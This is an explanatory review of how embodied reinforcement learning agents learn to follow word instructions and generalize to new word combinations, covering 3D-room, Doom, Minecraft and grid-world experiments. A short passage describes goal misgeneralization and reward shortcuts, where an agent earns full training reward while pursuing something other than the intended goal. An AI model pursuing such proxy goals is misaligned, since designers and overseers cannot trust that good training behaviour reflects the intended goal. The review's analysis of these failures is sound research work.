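# Systematic generalization of goals given as words in embodied reinforcement learning agents

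## Goals given as words, and what it means for a word to fix a goal

Language-conditioned reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent to carry out short written instructions, such as "find the red ball", inside an environment that is usually a simulated 3D room or a grid of squares. The agent gets a reward, which is a number, if it reaches the red ball, and nothing or a penalty if it reaches something else. Nobody tells it what "red" or "ball" means. It starts out acting more or less at random, and over thousands of attempts it has to learn which words go with which things, mostly from the rewards. Researchers call this learned link between a word and the things, properties or actions it refers to *grounding*. They call an agent *embodied* when it perceives and acts from a position inside its environment.

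Older programs came with their word meanings built in. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1972) could carry out typed commands in a small simulated world, but Winograd had coded the meaning of each word by hand, and the program could not learn new words. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) contrast SHRDLU with an agent they built at DeepMind, which starts with very little prior knowledge and takes in only pixels and text.

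*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli et al., 2019) distinguishes tasks in which language is part of the problem from tasks in which it only helps, as a game manual would. "Find the red ball" is part of the problem, because without the sentence the agent cannot know which object earns the reward. Most of the work surveyed uses synthetic language, which a program generates from templates and a small vocabulary. Such language is limited, but that is useful here because the experimenter can list every phrase on which the agent ever earned a reward.

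### The set-up

Training consists of episodes. At the start of each episode, the environment places the agent and some objects in a room and issues an instruction. At each step, the agent gets an image of what lies in front of it and chooses an action, such as turning left or moving forward. In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) built an environment on the video game Doom. An episode there ends when the agent reaches any object or runs out of time. The agent gets a positive reward for reaching the object that fits the instruction and a negative reward for reaching any other. In their simplest task, Hermann and colleagues put two objects in a room, gave a reward of +1 for the right one and −1 for the wrong one, and stopped the episode after 300 steps.

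Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DAIL*, give a recent formal version. There is a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of instructions L. The environment draws a starting state and an instruction l, and a transition rule P gives the probability of each next state. The reward is a function r(s, a, l) of the state, the action and the instruction. A language-conditioned policy π(a | s, l) is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in a state under an instruction. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

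Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, l),

the sum of rewards over the steps t, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In a 3D room the agent has only its camera image to go on, not the full state, so in practice the policy also needs some memory.

This is a language task because the reward depends on the instruction l. In the same room, the same movement to touch the red ball earns +1 if the instruction is "red ball" and −1 if it is "blue cube". If each room always came with its own fixed instruction, a policy could collect full reward by looking at the room and ignoring the words, which is known as a *vision shortcut*. Experimenters therefore vary the instruction independently of the room.

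*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) uses a network that is close to the simplest that can do the task. One part processes the image, another processes the instruction word by word, and the network joins their outputs into a single list of numbers. At every step, a memory component takes in this list and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the estimate and less likely when they turn out worse. Whatever the agent learns about a word such as "red" is stored in the connection weights, since the network has no dictionary and no component reserved for that word.

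A line of code checks whether the object the agent touched has the right labels, and the agent receives a number that doesn't indicate which properties were checked. Any rule that agrees with this check on the training episodes earns as much reward as the rule the designers had in mind. For example, if every red ball in training was also the largest object in the room, an agent that went to the largest object whenever the instruction was "red ball" would collect full reward. Full reward in training therefore doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing what "red" and "ball" name or something that only coincided with it.

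Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, care about the answer because reward is one of the main tools for shaping what a system does, and designers want the goal to attach to a concept rather than to whatever accompanied it in training. If the goal attaches to the wrong thing, the system can look fine throughout training and then competently pursue something else in a new situation, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. When the goal is "red ball", the experimenter knows exactly what the words should refer to and can build rooms in which rival goals lead to different objects. This is an easy case because a camera can register colour and shape, while most of the goals that worry alignment researchers have no such visible features.

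### Systematic generalization

The usual test is to combine familiar words in a new way, an idea that comes from an old dispute about the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. Later papers, including one by Hill and colleagues, use "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Anyone who understands one of these sentences understands the other, even on first hearing it. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property *systematicity* and contrast it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, any part of which can be learned without the rest. A phrase-book learner might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that real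 speakers can say both because sentences have parts and a word makes roughly the same contribution to every sentence it occurs in.

They meant this as an argument against neural networks as a theory of the mind. According to *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, much of the discussion since then has concerned whether networks can explain systematicity without simply implementing a symbolic system. The experiments with agents test only whether a given network, after a given training, behaves as the structure of the language implies it should. *Systematic generalization* here means handling new combinations of familiar words correctly because the system has learned the parts and how they combine. Hill and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree, and add that human reasoning is often not perfectly systematic either.

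The "because" in that definition is the hard part to verify. An experimenter can watch an agent walk to the black sphere but has to infer why, and the quality of the test limits how reliable that inference can be.

Colour-shape phrases are also an easier test than Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. An agent that ignored word order could still find a red ball, because a red ball is anything that is both red and a ball, but it could not tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) includes a harder kind of combination in its grid-world tests, which are for models that learn from demonstrations instead of reward. The training data leave out every example in which a circle of one particular size is "the small circle". During training, that circle is only called "the circle" or, next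 to smaller ones, "the large circle". To get the new phrase right, a model has to treat "small" as a comparison with the other objects present.

Phrase-book learning can fail even without new combinations if there are too few examples of each instruction. Xie and colleagues used numbers as instructions and assigned them at random to ten goal positions, so learning one instruction did not help with any other. The agents learned from 1,024 recorded trajectories. With fewer than about 16 instructions, they reached the right position at a high rate. Success dropped sharply as the number of instructions rose towards 512, which leaves an average of two trajectories per instruction, and doubling the size of the network did not prevent this. A learner that uses the parts of phrases can avoid much of this problem, because 25 colour-shape phrases contain only ten different words.

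Fetching the red ball takes more than grounding, though. The agent has to tell red things from things of other colours, link the word "red" to that difference, and act on the link by searching the room, remembering what it saw and steering past the wrong objects. Hermann and colleagues point out that before the agent can learn any words, it must discover that objects are distinct from walls and floors, and must learn to look and move in the same direction. A success rate alone doesn't show which of these abilities an agent lacks, but scores on the trained phrases help to separate them. If an agent reliably fetches black cubes and red spheres, it can evidently see black, recognise spheres and cross a room. If it then fails on "black sphere", the trouble probably lies in how it combines the words, or in how its vision copes with an object it has never seen.

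### Held-out pairs and distractors: a worked example

Five colours (red, green, blue, yellow, black) and five shapes (capsule, cube, cylinder, prism, sphere) make 25 pairs. *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (Lin, Azaman and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on 20 of these pairs in a simulated 3D room and held out five: red capsule, green cube, blue cylinder, yellow prism and black sphere. Every word still occurs in four training pairs, so the agent has met "black" and "sphere" many times before it first meets "black sphere". The test is *zero-shot*, meaning that the agent gets no further training on the new pairs.

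The room now contains two objects, the target and one *distractor*, which the instruction does not describe. The distractor has the target's colour but a different shape in half the trials, and the target's shape but a different colour in the rest. An agent that picks at random is right 50% of the time, which is the *chance level*.

The agent might have memorised a list that pairs each of the 20 trained phrases with the look of one object, in which case it can only guess when the phrase is new. It might have learned a colour-only rule, going to whatever has the named colour and guessing when both objects have it. Or it might have learned the compositional rule, going to the object that has both the named colour and the named shape. It could also combine these, for example by using its list for trained phrases and the colour-only rule for new ones.

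| What the agent has learned | Trained phrase, distractor of same colour | Trained phrase, distractor of same shape | Held-out phrase, distractor of same colour | Held-out phrase, distractor of same shape | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised list | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour-only rule | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| List, with colour for new phrases | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
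| Compositional rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 75% is the average of 100% and 50%, and it is well above chance even though the agent ignores half of each new phrase. Held-out phrases with a same-colour distractor matter most, because the compositional rule beats 50% on them and the colour-only rule does not. An agent that attends only to shape shows the opposite pattern, so a careful test needs both kinds of distractor and a separate score for each. The colour-only rule is a plausible thing for an agent to learn. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), an agent that had learned equal numbers of colour and shape words still leaned towards colour.

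Randomly chosen distractors would hide most of this. Only 4 of the other 24 objects share the target's colour, so with one random distractor a colour-only agent has to guess in one trial out of six and scores about 92%. Adding objects lowers the chance level but doesn't solve the problem, since with three different random distractors chance is 25% and the colour-only agent still scores about 77%. The same arithmetic applies during training. If no training distractor shared the target's colour, the colour-only rule would earn full reward and the agent would have no training signal for learning about shape.

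Longer phrases need more distractors to test whether an agent uses every word. Hermann and colleagues illustrate their environment with the instruction "pick the pink striped ladder" in a room that contains the target and three distractors: an entirely pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. An agent that ignores "striped" could pick the entirely pink ladder, and one that ignores "ladder" could pick the chair. But an agent that ignores "pink" would still pick the target, because it is the only striped ladder in the room. Other rooms may reveal this error, but only if they contain a striped ladder of another colour.

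The choice of held-out pairs also matters, because some choices let an agent pass the test by elimination. The five held-out pairs above have no colour or shape in common, so any distractor that shares the target's colour or shape must be an object from training. If an agent with a memorised list is told "black sphere" and sees a black sphere and a black cube, it could work out that the cube goes with a different phrase and take the other object. It would score 100% on the held-out pairs without combining anything. Elimination stops working when both objects in the test room are new as targets and still share a colour or a shape. That requires holding out a block of pairs, for instance red and black cubes together with red and black spheres. Hill and colleagues go further in one of their grid-world tasks. They train on half of the colour-shape combinations, as both targets and distractors,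 and use only the other half in the test.

Letting held-out objects appear as distractors during training can affect the test score. If the agent sees black spheres in training and always loses reward for touching one, it may learn to avoid them, and its score on "black sphere" could then fall below 50%. A score clearly below chance usually means the agent has learned a definite wrong rule, provided it does reach an object and doesn't run out of time. Hill and colleagues saw a below-chance score with negation. After training on "not" with only six different objects, their agent picked the correct object for new "not" phrases 40% of the time, so it more often went to the object the instruction excluded.

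With only five held-out pairs, an average can also hide a complete failure on one of them. An agent that finds four of the five every time and guesses on the fifth scores 90%.

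## Tests of new word combinations in 3D rooms

Most agents tested on new phrases in 3D rooms share one design. They differ mainly in how they combine words with images and in what they learn from besides reward.

### The standard agent

At each step, the agent of Hermann and colleagues passes a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels through a *convolutional network*, which slides small filters across it. Each filter responds to one visual pattern, and its responses at all positions form a grid called a *feature map*. The network has three layers of filters, and each layer after the first detects patterns in the previous layer's maps. The last layer produces 64 maps of 7 by 7, or 3,136 numbers. Training determines what each filter detects. If telling red from blue helps to earn reward, some filters can become something like red detectors.

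The agent processes the instruction separately. Each word has its own list of 128 numbers, which training adjusts. For most tasks, Hermann and colleagues add up the lists for the words in the instruction. This *bag of words* discards word order, but the agent trained faster with it. Where order matters, they use an *LSTM* (long short-term memory), a network that takes in one word at a time and updates a running summary. Hill and colleagues use an LSTM for every instruction. Both methods turn the instruction into 128 numbers.

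The agent then joins the two results by *concatenation*, placing the 128 numbers after the 3,136. This step doesn't relate the words to the image, so the later layers still have to learn that the word "red" should change the response to some of the visual numbers but not others.

A second LSTM takes in the joined list at every step and serves as the agent's memory, so the agent can turn away from an object and still retain some information about it. The agent uses this memory to compute the probabilities of the available actions (26 in Hill and colleagues' room) and a prediction of future reward, called the *value estimate*.

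Training uses an *actor-critic* method, in which the value estimate (the critic) serves as the yardstick for the actions (the actor). Write hₜ for the state of the memory at step t, V(hₜ) for the value estimate and Rₜ for the discounted reward that the agent collects from that step on. The difference

Aₜ = Rₜ − V(hₜ)

is the *advantage*. Training moves the weights in the direction Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ), so the size of the advantage sets how strongly it encourages or discourages the chosen action aₜ. It also moves V(hₜ) towards Rₜ.

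If touching the right object earns +1 and touching the wrong one earns −1, with no discounting, the value estimate is near 0 while the agent is guessing between two objects. A right touch then has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. Once the agent is right 95% of the time, the estimate is near 0.9, so a right touch has an advantage of only 0.1 and changes little, while a wrong one has an advantage of −1.9. The resulting corrections pass back through the memory and the joined list into both input networks. When reward is the only training signal, this is the only way that touching a red ball can affect the filters or the numbers for "red".

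### Colour and shape words

Hermann and colleagues trained their first agent in simple two-object rooms on 59 single words for shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and relative shades. With reward as its only training signal, the agent had learned nothing after millions of episodes.

The agent began to learn when its training included four prediction tasks, which gave the network something to learn from at every step. *Temporal autoencoding* trains the network to predict the next image from the current image and the chosen action. *Language prediction* trains it to predict the instruction word from the image. *Reward prediction* and *value replay* give it extra practice at predicting reward. The agent learned fastest with all four tasks.

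The agent learns to link words to visual features from language prediction as well as from reward, which makes it harder to tell what reward contributed. An object that fits the word is always somewhere in the room, so red things come into view more often when the word is "red". A network that learns to guess the word from the image therefore learns this link without being rewarded for it, though reward still determines how the agent acts on the link.

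The later agents of Chaplot and colleagues, Hill and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues all learned without this help, through actor-critic training on reward. So reward alone can ground words, and the early failure probably resulted from that particular set-up. The reward may have come too rarely, since an episode could run for 300 steps and end without any.

To test new phrases, Hermann and colleagues used 40 shapes and 13 colours. They held out phrases that combine one of five shapes (ice lolly, ladder, mug, pencil, suitcase) with one of four colours (red, magenta, grey, purple). They report that these were about 10% of all colour-shape pairs, but 20 of 520 pairs is about 4%. One group of agents trained on single words and the remaining pairs. Another trained only on the pairs and never received single words such as "red" or "ladder".

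In the test rooms, both the target and the distractor came from the held-out pairs, and no held-out pair appeared as a distractor in training, so an agent could not find the target by ruling out an object it already knew. The test is less good at detecting an agent that uses only half of the phrase. If the distractors were drawn at random from the other 19 held-out pairs, only 4 of those pairs would share the target's colour, and an agent that went by colour alone would score about 89%, compared with 50% by chance.

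Both groups learned to follow the new phrases. The agents trained only on word pairs needed fewer episodes, which is a little surprising, since they had to work out what each word contributed without ever seeing it alone. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a two-word instruction carries more information per episode.

They also tested comparative words. An agent learned "larger" and "smaller" on ten shapes, always choosing between two objects of the same shape, and then applied the words to five other shapes with almost perfect accuracy. It was less accurate when it learned "lighter" and "darker" on seven colours and applied them to four new ones, though still clearly above chance. They guess that a few colours are too small a sample to infer what people mean by a lighter shade.

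These results are learning curves that average the best five of 16 runs with different training settings, so they show what the agent can learn under favourable settings but give little information about how often runs fail. Hill and colleagues later repeated the colour-shape test in the same simulator with ten colours and ten shapes, holding out only four pairs (red and green hats, and red and green ice lollies). The distractor always shared either the target's colour or its shape. Five agents with different random starting weights averaged 97% on the held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A colour-only rule would score about 75% if both kinds of distractor were equally common, so these agents must have been using both words. This is good evidence that the agents can generalize to new combinations, but it covers only four phrases after training on the other 96.

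### Gated attention

Concatenation leaves it to training to discover that words should select visual features. Chaplot and colleagues built the selection into the network. In *gated attention*, the instruction goes through a recurrent network and one further layer, which produces 64 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of the 64 feature maps. The agent multiplies every value in a map by that map's number:

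output map i = aᵢ × feature map i.

If one map responds to green things and another to pillars, the instruction "go to the green pillar" can keep these two near full strength and turn the rest down towards zero. The part of the network that chooses actions then receives mostly relevant information. The network still has to learn what each map should respond to and which gates each word should open.

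"Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding" compared gating with concatenation as ways to combine the instruction with the image, keeping the rest of the agent the same. The agents trained in Doom rooms on 55 of 70 instructions, which were built from words for objects, colours and sizes. The other 15 were used only in the test and contained new attribute-object combinations. Each room held the target and four randomly chosen distractors, so picking an object at random would succeed 20% of the time. In the easy rooms, the five objects stood in a row in front of the agent. In the medium rooms, they were scattered within view. In the hard rooms, they were also scattered, but the agent started from a random place and might have to search for the target.

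| Rooms | Way of joining | Trained instructions | Held-out instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Concatenation | 100% | 80% |
| Easy | Gated attention | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | Concatenation | 80% | 54% |
| Medium | Gated attention | 89% | 75% |
| Hard | Concatenation | 24% | 12% |
| Hard | Gated attention | 83% | 73% |

In the hard rooms, the gated agent succeeded 73% of the time on new instructions and the concatenation agent 12%. Most of this gap doesn't reflect a difference in generalization, because the concatenation agent barely beat chance on the instructions it had trained on and so had little to generalize from. (It could score below the chance level of 20% because running out of time also counted as a failure.) In the easy rooms, where both agents had learned the task perfectly, gating made no difference on new instructions. The results from the medium rooms best support the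 idea that gating helps with new combinations specifically, because the concatenation agent's success rate there was 26 points lower on new instructions than on trained ones, while the gated agent's was 14 points lower.

Even in the easy rooms, agents with perfect training scores failed about one in five test episodes. With 15 held-out instructions, an average of 80% could mean that an agent always failed on three of them and always succeeded on the other 12. The instruction list also contains 16 phrases in two word orders each, such as "tall green torch" and "green tall torch". An agent that had trained on one order would find the other easier than a truly new combination.

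Gating also made it possible to inspect the agent by reading its 64 gate values for any instruction. Chaplot and colleagues found that gate 18 opened for instructions that mentioned armour, gate 8 for the skull-shaped key and gate 36 for pillars. No gate opened for every instruction with the word "object", as expected, since "red object" doesn't specify a type of object. When they plotted the gate values of all instructions, those for red, blue, green and yellow targets formed separate clusters. The held-out instructions fitted the same pattern.

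The gate values show that the agent splits a phrase into reusable parts, which partly explains why it can follow new phrases. An agent that had only memorised a list of phrases would not be expected to reuse the pillar gate for a new phrase about a pillar. But the gate values depend only on the instruction, so they don't show what map 36 responds to in the image. The agent's success in reaching pillars suggests that the map responds to pillars, rather than to something that usually appeared with them.

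An agent may also be unable to use a word outside the task in which it learned it. In *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained earlier models designed for a single task, including gated ones, both to follow instructions and to answer questions. They found that the models could not use words learned only from questions to follow instructions.

### Verbs with new objects

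Colours and shapes are visible to an agent, whereas a verb determines what it should do once it has found the object. Agents did poorly in an early test of new verb-object pairs. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) trained agents in a 3D world based on the game Minecraft to visit, pick up or transform seven types of object, such as pigs and cats. The agents received each task as a code for the action and a code for the object, in effect a two-word instruction. They succeeded on 99.8% of attempts at the pairs used in training, but on only 34.8% of attempts at the pairs left out.

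The agent in that experiment also had to signal correctly when the task was finished, but this requirement explains little of the low score. According to their *Supplementary Material*, the agent earned +1 for finishing and lost 0.1 for every step, up to 50 steps, so the worst possible result was about −5. The average on new pairs was −3.7, so on most attempts the agents must have wandered for a long time or never finished the task.

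Oh and colleagues fixed this with an extra training objective based on analogies. The network turns each task into a list of numbers, φ. The objective pushes these lists towards the pattern

φ(visit, pig) − φ(visit, cat) ≈ φ(pick up, pig) − φ(pick up, cat),

so that swapping one object for another makes the same difference whatever the verb. Success on the new pairs rose to 99.5%. But the designers had now told the network that verbs and objects combine independently, which is a large part of what a test of systematic generalization is meant to find out. Chaplot and colleagues make a similar complaint when they note that the method builds in some prior linguistic knowledge.

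Hill and colleagues got the transfer with the standard agent and no analogy objective. Their room contained two everyday objects in random positions, and the agent received instructions such as "find a helicopter" or "lift a helicopter". To find an object, the agent had to come within two metres of it and keep its gaze on it for five time steps without lifting it. To lift an object, the agent had to hold it above half a metre for two seconds. The agent earned a reward for finding or lifting the right object. If it found or lifted the wrong one, the episode ended with no reward.

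The agent learned to find all of the objects but to lift only 31 of them, mostly household things such as books, forks and mugs. The 12 objects it had learned only to find were mostly vehicles, such as a bus, a plane and a rocket. When told to lift one of these, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. An agent that had memorised what to do with "helicopter" would have walked up to the helicopter and only looked at it, because no other response to the word had earned a reward.

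In a variant, the agent lifted every object in training, but only under instructions that gave a colour, such as "lift a green object". It learned the objects' names from instructions to find them. In the test it had to lift objects by name, and again it was nearly perfect. The agent had already practised lifting the objects, so the test bears on whether it could combine "lift" with a word that had only followed "find".

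Placing an object on a surface takes longer than lifting it and leaves more room for error. Hill and colleagues put a bed, a tray and three smaller objects in a room, and the instruction named one of the small objects and one of the two surfaces. The agent earned a reward for placing the right object on the right surface, and the episode ended without a reward if it placed a wrong object on either one. In training, the agent had learned to lift all of the small objects used in the experiment but to place only some of them. It succeeded more than 90% of the time when told to place one of the ten it had only lifted. An agent that put a random object on a random surface would succeed one time in six.

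The lifting result is less impressive given how little lifting varies between objects in this room. Hill and colleagues point out that the movements needed to lift an object don't depend on its shape, and depend on its size only to a degree. The agent takes a "grab" action near the object and holds on while raising it. It needs no different grip for a fork and a bus, and a white box appears around any object within reach. "Lift" therefore makes the same contribution to every instruction, so an agent can always be right by learning one routine and applying it to whatever the noun picks out. That would not work with a real hand, which needs different grips for different objects. Putting is a somewhat better test because the shape of a held object affects whether it catches on the head of the bed, and the agent still did well.

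It is unclear why this agent succeeded where Oh and colleagues' agent failed. The number of objects may be one reason, since training on a verb with 31 objects encourages the agent to separate the verb from the object far more than training with a handful does. Hill and colleagues' comparisons of training sets and viewpoints also suggest that such features of the environment matter a great deal.

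### Learning single words first

The worked example earlier in this report used the 20 trained and five held-out colour-shape pairs from Lin and colleagues. In their experiment, each room contained four objects, so an agent choosing at random would be right 25% of the time. Their agent followed the standard design, except that it received the colour and shape in each instruction as separate codes through different inputs. It therefore never had to learn that "red" and "cube" belong to different categories.

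The agent earned 10 points for reaching the target. It lost 3 for hitting a wrong object, 1 for hitting a wall and 10 for using up its 500 steps. Lin and colleagues counted the task as learned when the average reward over 100 episodes reached 9. On average, three agents reached this standard on the trained pairs after about 67,000 training episodes, but not until about 95,000 on the held-out pairs, which they never trained on.

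The strictness of the standard depends on whether an episode ends when the agent hits a wrong object. If it does, the agent has to be right about 92% of the time to average a reward of 9. If the episode continues, the agent can hit one wrong object in every three episodes and still pass. An agent that went by colour alone might then pass too. With three distractors chosen at random, it would hit a wrong object of the right colour about once in four episodes and average 9.25, ignoring collisions with walls. Success rates for each kind of distractor would show whether an agent relies on colour alone, which an average reward can't show.

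Lin and colleagues then pretrained agents on single-word instructions, such as "black" or "cube". The agent had to go to the one object that fitted the word, whatever its other attribute. When these agents moved on to word pairs, they needed about 600 episodes to reach the standard on the trained pairs and 5,500 on the held-out ones. Lin and colleagues describe these as speed-ups of 100 and 20 times, respectively.

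But pretraining on single words took 168,000 episodes. Counting those, the agents needed about 168,600 episodes for the trained colour-shape pairs, 2.5 times as many as agents trained only on pairs, and 173,500 for the held-out pairs, 1.8 times as many. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that agents generalized sooner when they trained on pairs alone. Pretraining therefore saves episodes only when an agent that knows the words is already available, or when the same words will be used for several tasks. Hermann and colleagues also saw a benefit from reusing what an agent had learned. An agent that already knew 20 shape words learned another 20 faster than an agent that knew only two, and much faster than one that started from scratch.

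Single words did help on harder tests. In one, the agents had to follow a one-word instruction. In another, each target was a pair of objects of the same colour, and the instruction had three words, such as "red cube cylinder". None of the agents had trained on three-word instructions. The table gives average rewards, where 10 is the maximum.

| Training | Episodes | Single words, held-out objects | Three words, overlapping with trained pairs | Three words, no overlap |
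|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 67,400 | 3.08 | 2.84 | −5.10 |
| Pairs only, for longer | 168,600 | −2.05 | −8.27 | −23.2 |
| Single words only | 168,000 | (trained on this task) | 1.19 | −4.02 |
| Single words, then pairs | 168,600 | 7.58 | 5.49 | 5.55 |

After 168,600 episodes of training, the agents that learned single words first did far better than those trained only on pairs. Part of the difference arises because longer training on pairs made the pairs-only agents worse, so this comparison overstates the benefit of two-stage training. Even compared with the better of the two pairs-only results, though, the two-stage agents scored clearly higher on three-word instructions with no overlap, at 5.55 against −5.10. Their score was still well below the 9 that Lin and colleagues required to count a task as learned.

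The poor scores of the pairs-only agents on single words cast doubt on the idea that success on held-out pairs shows a separate understanding of each word. If an agent can go to a black sphere because it has learned "black" and "sphere", it should also be able to follow "black" alone. One possible explanation is that a single word leaves one of the two inputs empty, which never happened during training on pairs, and a network may respond badly to that for reasons unrelated to meaning. The other possibility is that the agents had learned something that works only for pairs. An agent trained on single words has to treat black cubes and black capsules alike, but in training on pairs "black" always comes with a shape. Lin and colleagues favour an explanation along these lines, and it fits the decline with longer training, since training only on pairs doesn't require an agent to keep its response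 to "black" usable by itself.

### Determiners and prepositions

A follow-up, *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025), extends the approach to determiners, words that specify which one or how many, and prepositions, which relate one object to another. Neither kind of word describes a property that a filter could detect in a single object. To follow a preposition, the agent has to identify two objects and how they are arranged, so an agent that treats the instruction as a list of properties to look for will often go wrong.

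The paper claims to be the first to show that reinforcement learning agents can ground complex instructions of this kind, although Hermann and colleagues had already trained an agent on instructions with prepositions, such as "pick the red object next to the green object". Their rooms could contain several red and several green objects, but only one red object was next to a green one, so the agent could not succeed just by looking for red objects. It had to learn the task in a single room before it could do it in a larger layout with two rooms.

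The newer paper also tested its agents on cases they had not met in training. It concludes that the agents can take instructions apart and recombine the parts, and that they solved some of the unseen cases zero-shot and others few-shot, after a small amount of further training. The few-shot successes are weaker evidence of systematic generalization, because an agent that practises the new cases may simply be learning them. The objects were again simple shapes such as capsules and prisms, and the paper raises the concern that the results may not carry over to more realistic objects.

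## Grid-world tests and where generalization breaks down

A grid world is a board of squares, each of which can hold an object, a wall or the agent. It looks even less like the real world than a 3D room full of cubes and capsules, but it takes little computation to run. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) report in *BabyAI* that their grid world, MiniGrid, can produce over 3,000 frames per second on a modern laptop. At that speed, researchers can train many agents, each on different training data.

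A grid also gives the experimenter almost full control over what the agent meets in training. The experimenter can withhold a direction of travel or a sequence of actions as easily as a pair of words such as "red ball". A short code can describe each square, for example one number for the object's type and another for its colour, so a red ball looks the same from any distance or angle. If an agent can fetch red boxes and blue balls but fails on "red ball", poor vision is probably not the reason. Hill and colleagues examined whether this simplicity affects generalization by setting the same task in a grid world and a 3D room.

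### How much training BabyAI takes

BabyAI, which is built on MiniGrid, is a platform for measuring how much training an agent needs before it can follow instructions. The agent sees the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it and receives an instruction in "Baby Language", a small part of English with a fixed grammar. It has to go to, pick up or open an object, or put one object next to another. The objects are balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. Instructions can have several clauses, as in "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you", so the language contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ of them.

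The platform has 19 levels. In the easiest, the agent walks to the only object in a room, which requires no understanding of language. The hardest has nine rooms with locked doors and obstacles, and its instructions can use all of Baby Language. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues count a level as solved when the agent succeeds in at least 99% of episodes. They trained some agents on reward and others to imitate a hand-written program that can solve every level.

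| Task | Demonstrations needed | Rewarded episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8,000–12,000 | 16,000–17,000 |
| Go to a named object in one room | 148,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| Put one named object next to another in one room | 245,000–323,000 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |

Even with a million demonstrations, the agent succeeded only 77% of the time on the hardest level. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimate that a human could realistically do the teaching only if the agent needed at least a thousand times less data. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made small changes to the network that cut the number of rewarded episodes needed by up to two thirds. Their agent reached 90% on the hardest level by imitation, though they ran this test only once.

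Practice on an easier level helped only if it taught the right skill. Agents that had learned to go to a named object in one room needed about half as many demonstrations to learn to do the same in a maze. Agents that had learned to find the only object in a maze, which required no words, took longer to learn this task than agents that started from scratch.

These figures measure how fast agents learn, not whether they generalize systematically, because the same generator produces the training and test episodes. The scores on the hardest level suggest some recombination, since a million demonstrations cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sentences. But the scores don't separate results on familiar phrases from results on new ones.

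### New uses of "not" and "or"

In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) withheld combinations in MiniGrid and trained their agents on reward. They wrote the instructions in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what should happen and in what order. A basic task is to reach an object, something other than that object, or either of two objects. Longer formulas put such tasks in sequence, as in "get something different from grass, then collect grass, then use the workbench or the toolshed".

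A hand-written program breaks each formula into basic tasks and passes them to a neural network one at a time. The network learns by an actor-critic method. It receives a reward for reaching an object that satisfies the current task, a large penalty for reaching any other object, and a small penalty for every step.

The MiniGrid agents learned to fetch every object, but their training instructions used "not" and "or" with only six objects in one condition and 20 in another. The test used these words with other objects. An agent that has learned what "not" means and can recognise a blue key should avoid the key the first time it gets the instruction "not the blue key".

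León and colleagues tested whether agents were following the instruction by putting them in rooms with two objects, one that earned a reward and one that brought a penalty. A *reliable* instruction pointed to the rewarded object and a *deceptive* one to the penalised object. An agent that follows instructions should do well with reliable ones and badly with deceptive ones, while an agent that ignores them should score the same with both. The table gives the average rewards for instructions with "not", scaled so that an agent moving at random scores 1.

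| How the filters fit the grid | 6 objects, reliable | 6 objects, deceptive | 20 objects, reliable | 20 objects, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 2.01 | 0.41 | 5.03 | 0.16 |
| Partly | 2.83 | 0.44 | 2.77 | 0.34 |
| Not at all | 3.02 | 2.97 | 5.05 | 0.20 |

The rows differ in which convolutional network the agent uses. In an exact fit, the sizes and steps of the filters divide evenly into the squares of the grid, and the final feature maps have one position for each square. With only six training objects, the agent whose filters didn't fit the grid ignored the instruction, yet it earned the most reward when instructions were reliable. Choosing an agent by that reward alone would have selected the only one that didn't follow "not".

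León and colleagues conclude that agents can learn an abstract word like "not" from about six examples, whereas Hill and colleagues' results had suggested about 100. Matching the filters to the grid helped León and colleagues' agents, but it requires advance knowledge of the environment, which nobody has for a camera image of a real room. They also kept the version of each network that scored best on a separate set of withheld objects, and found that this step explains much of the difference from Hill and colleagues' results. So training on a few objects can produce a network that generalizes, but further training may not preserve that ability.

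Instructions with "or" were harder. When an instruction named two objects and only the second was in the room, the network whose filters fit exactly scored 1.81 with reliable instructions and 0.50 with deceptive ones after training on 20 objects. The network whose filters didn't fit scored 2.60 and 2.37, so the instruction had little effect on it.

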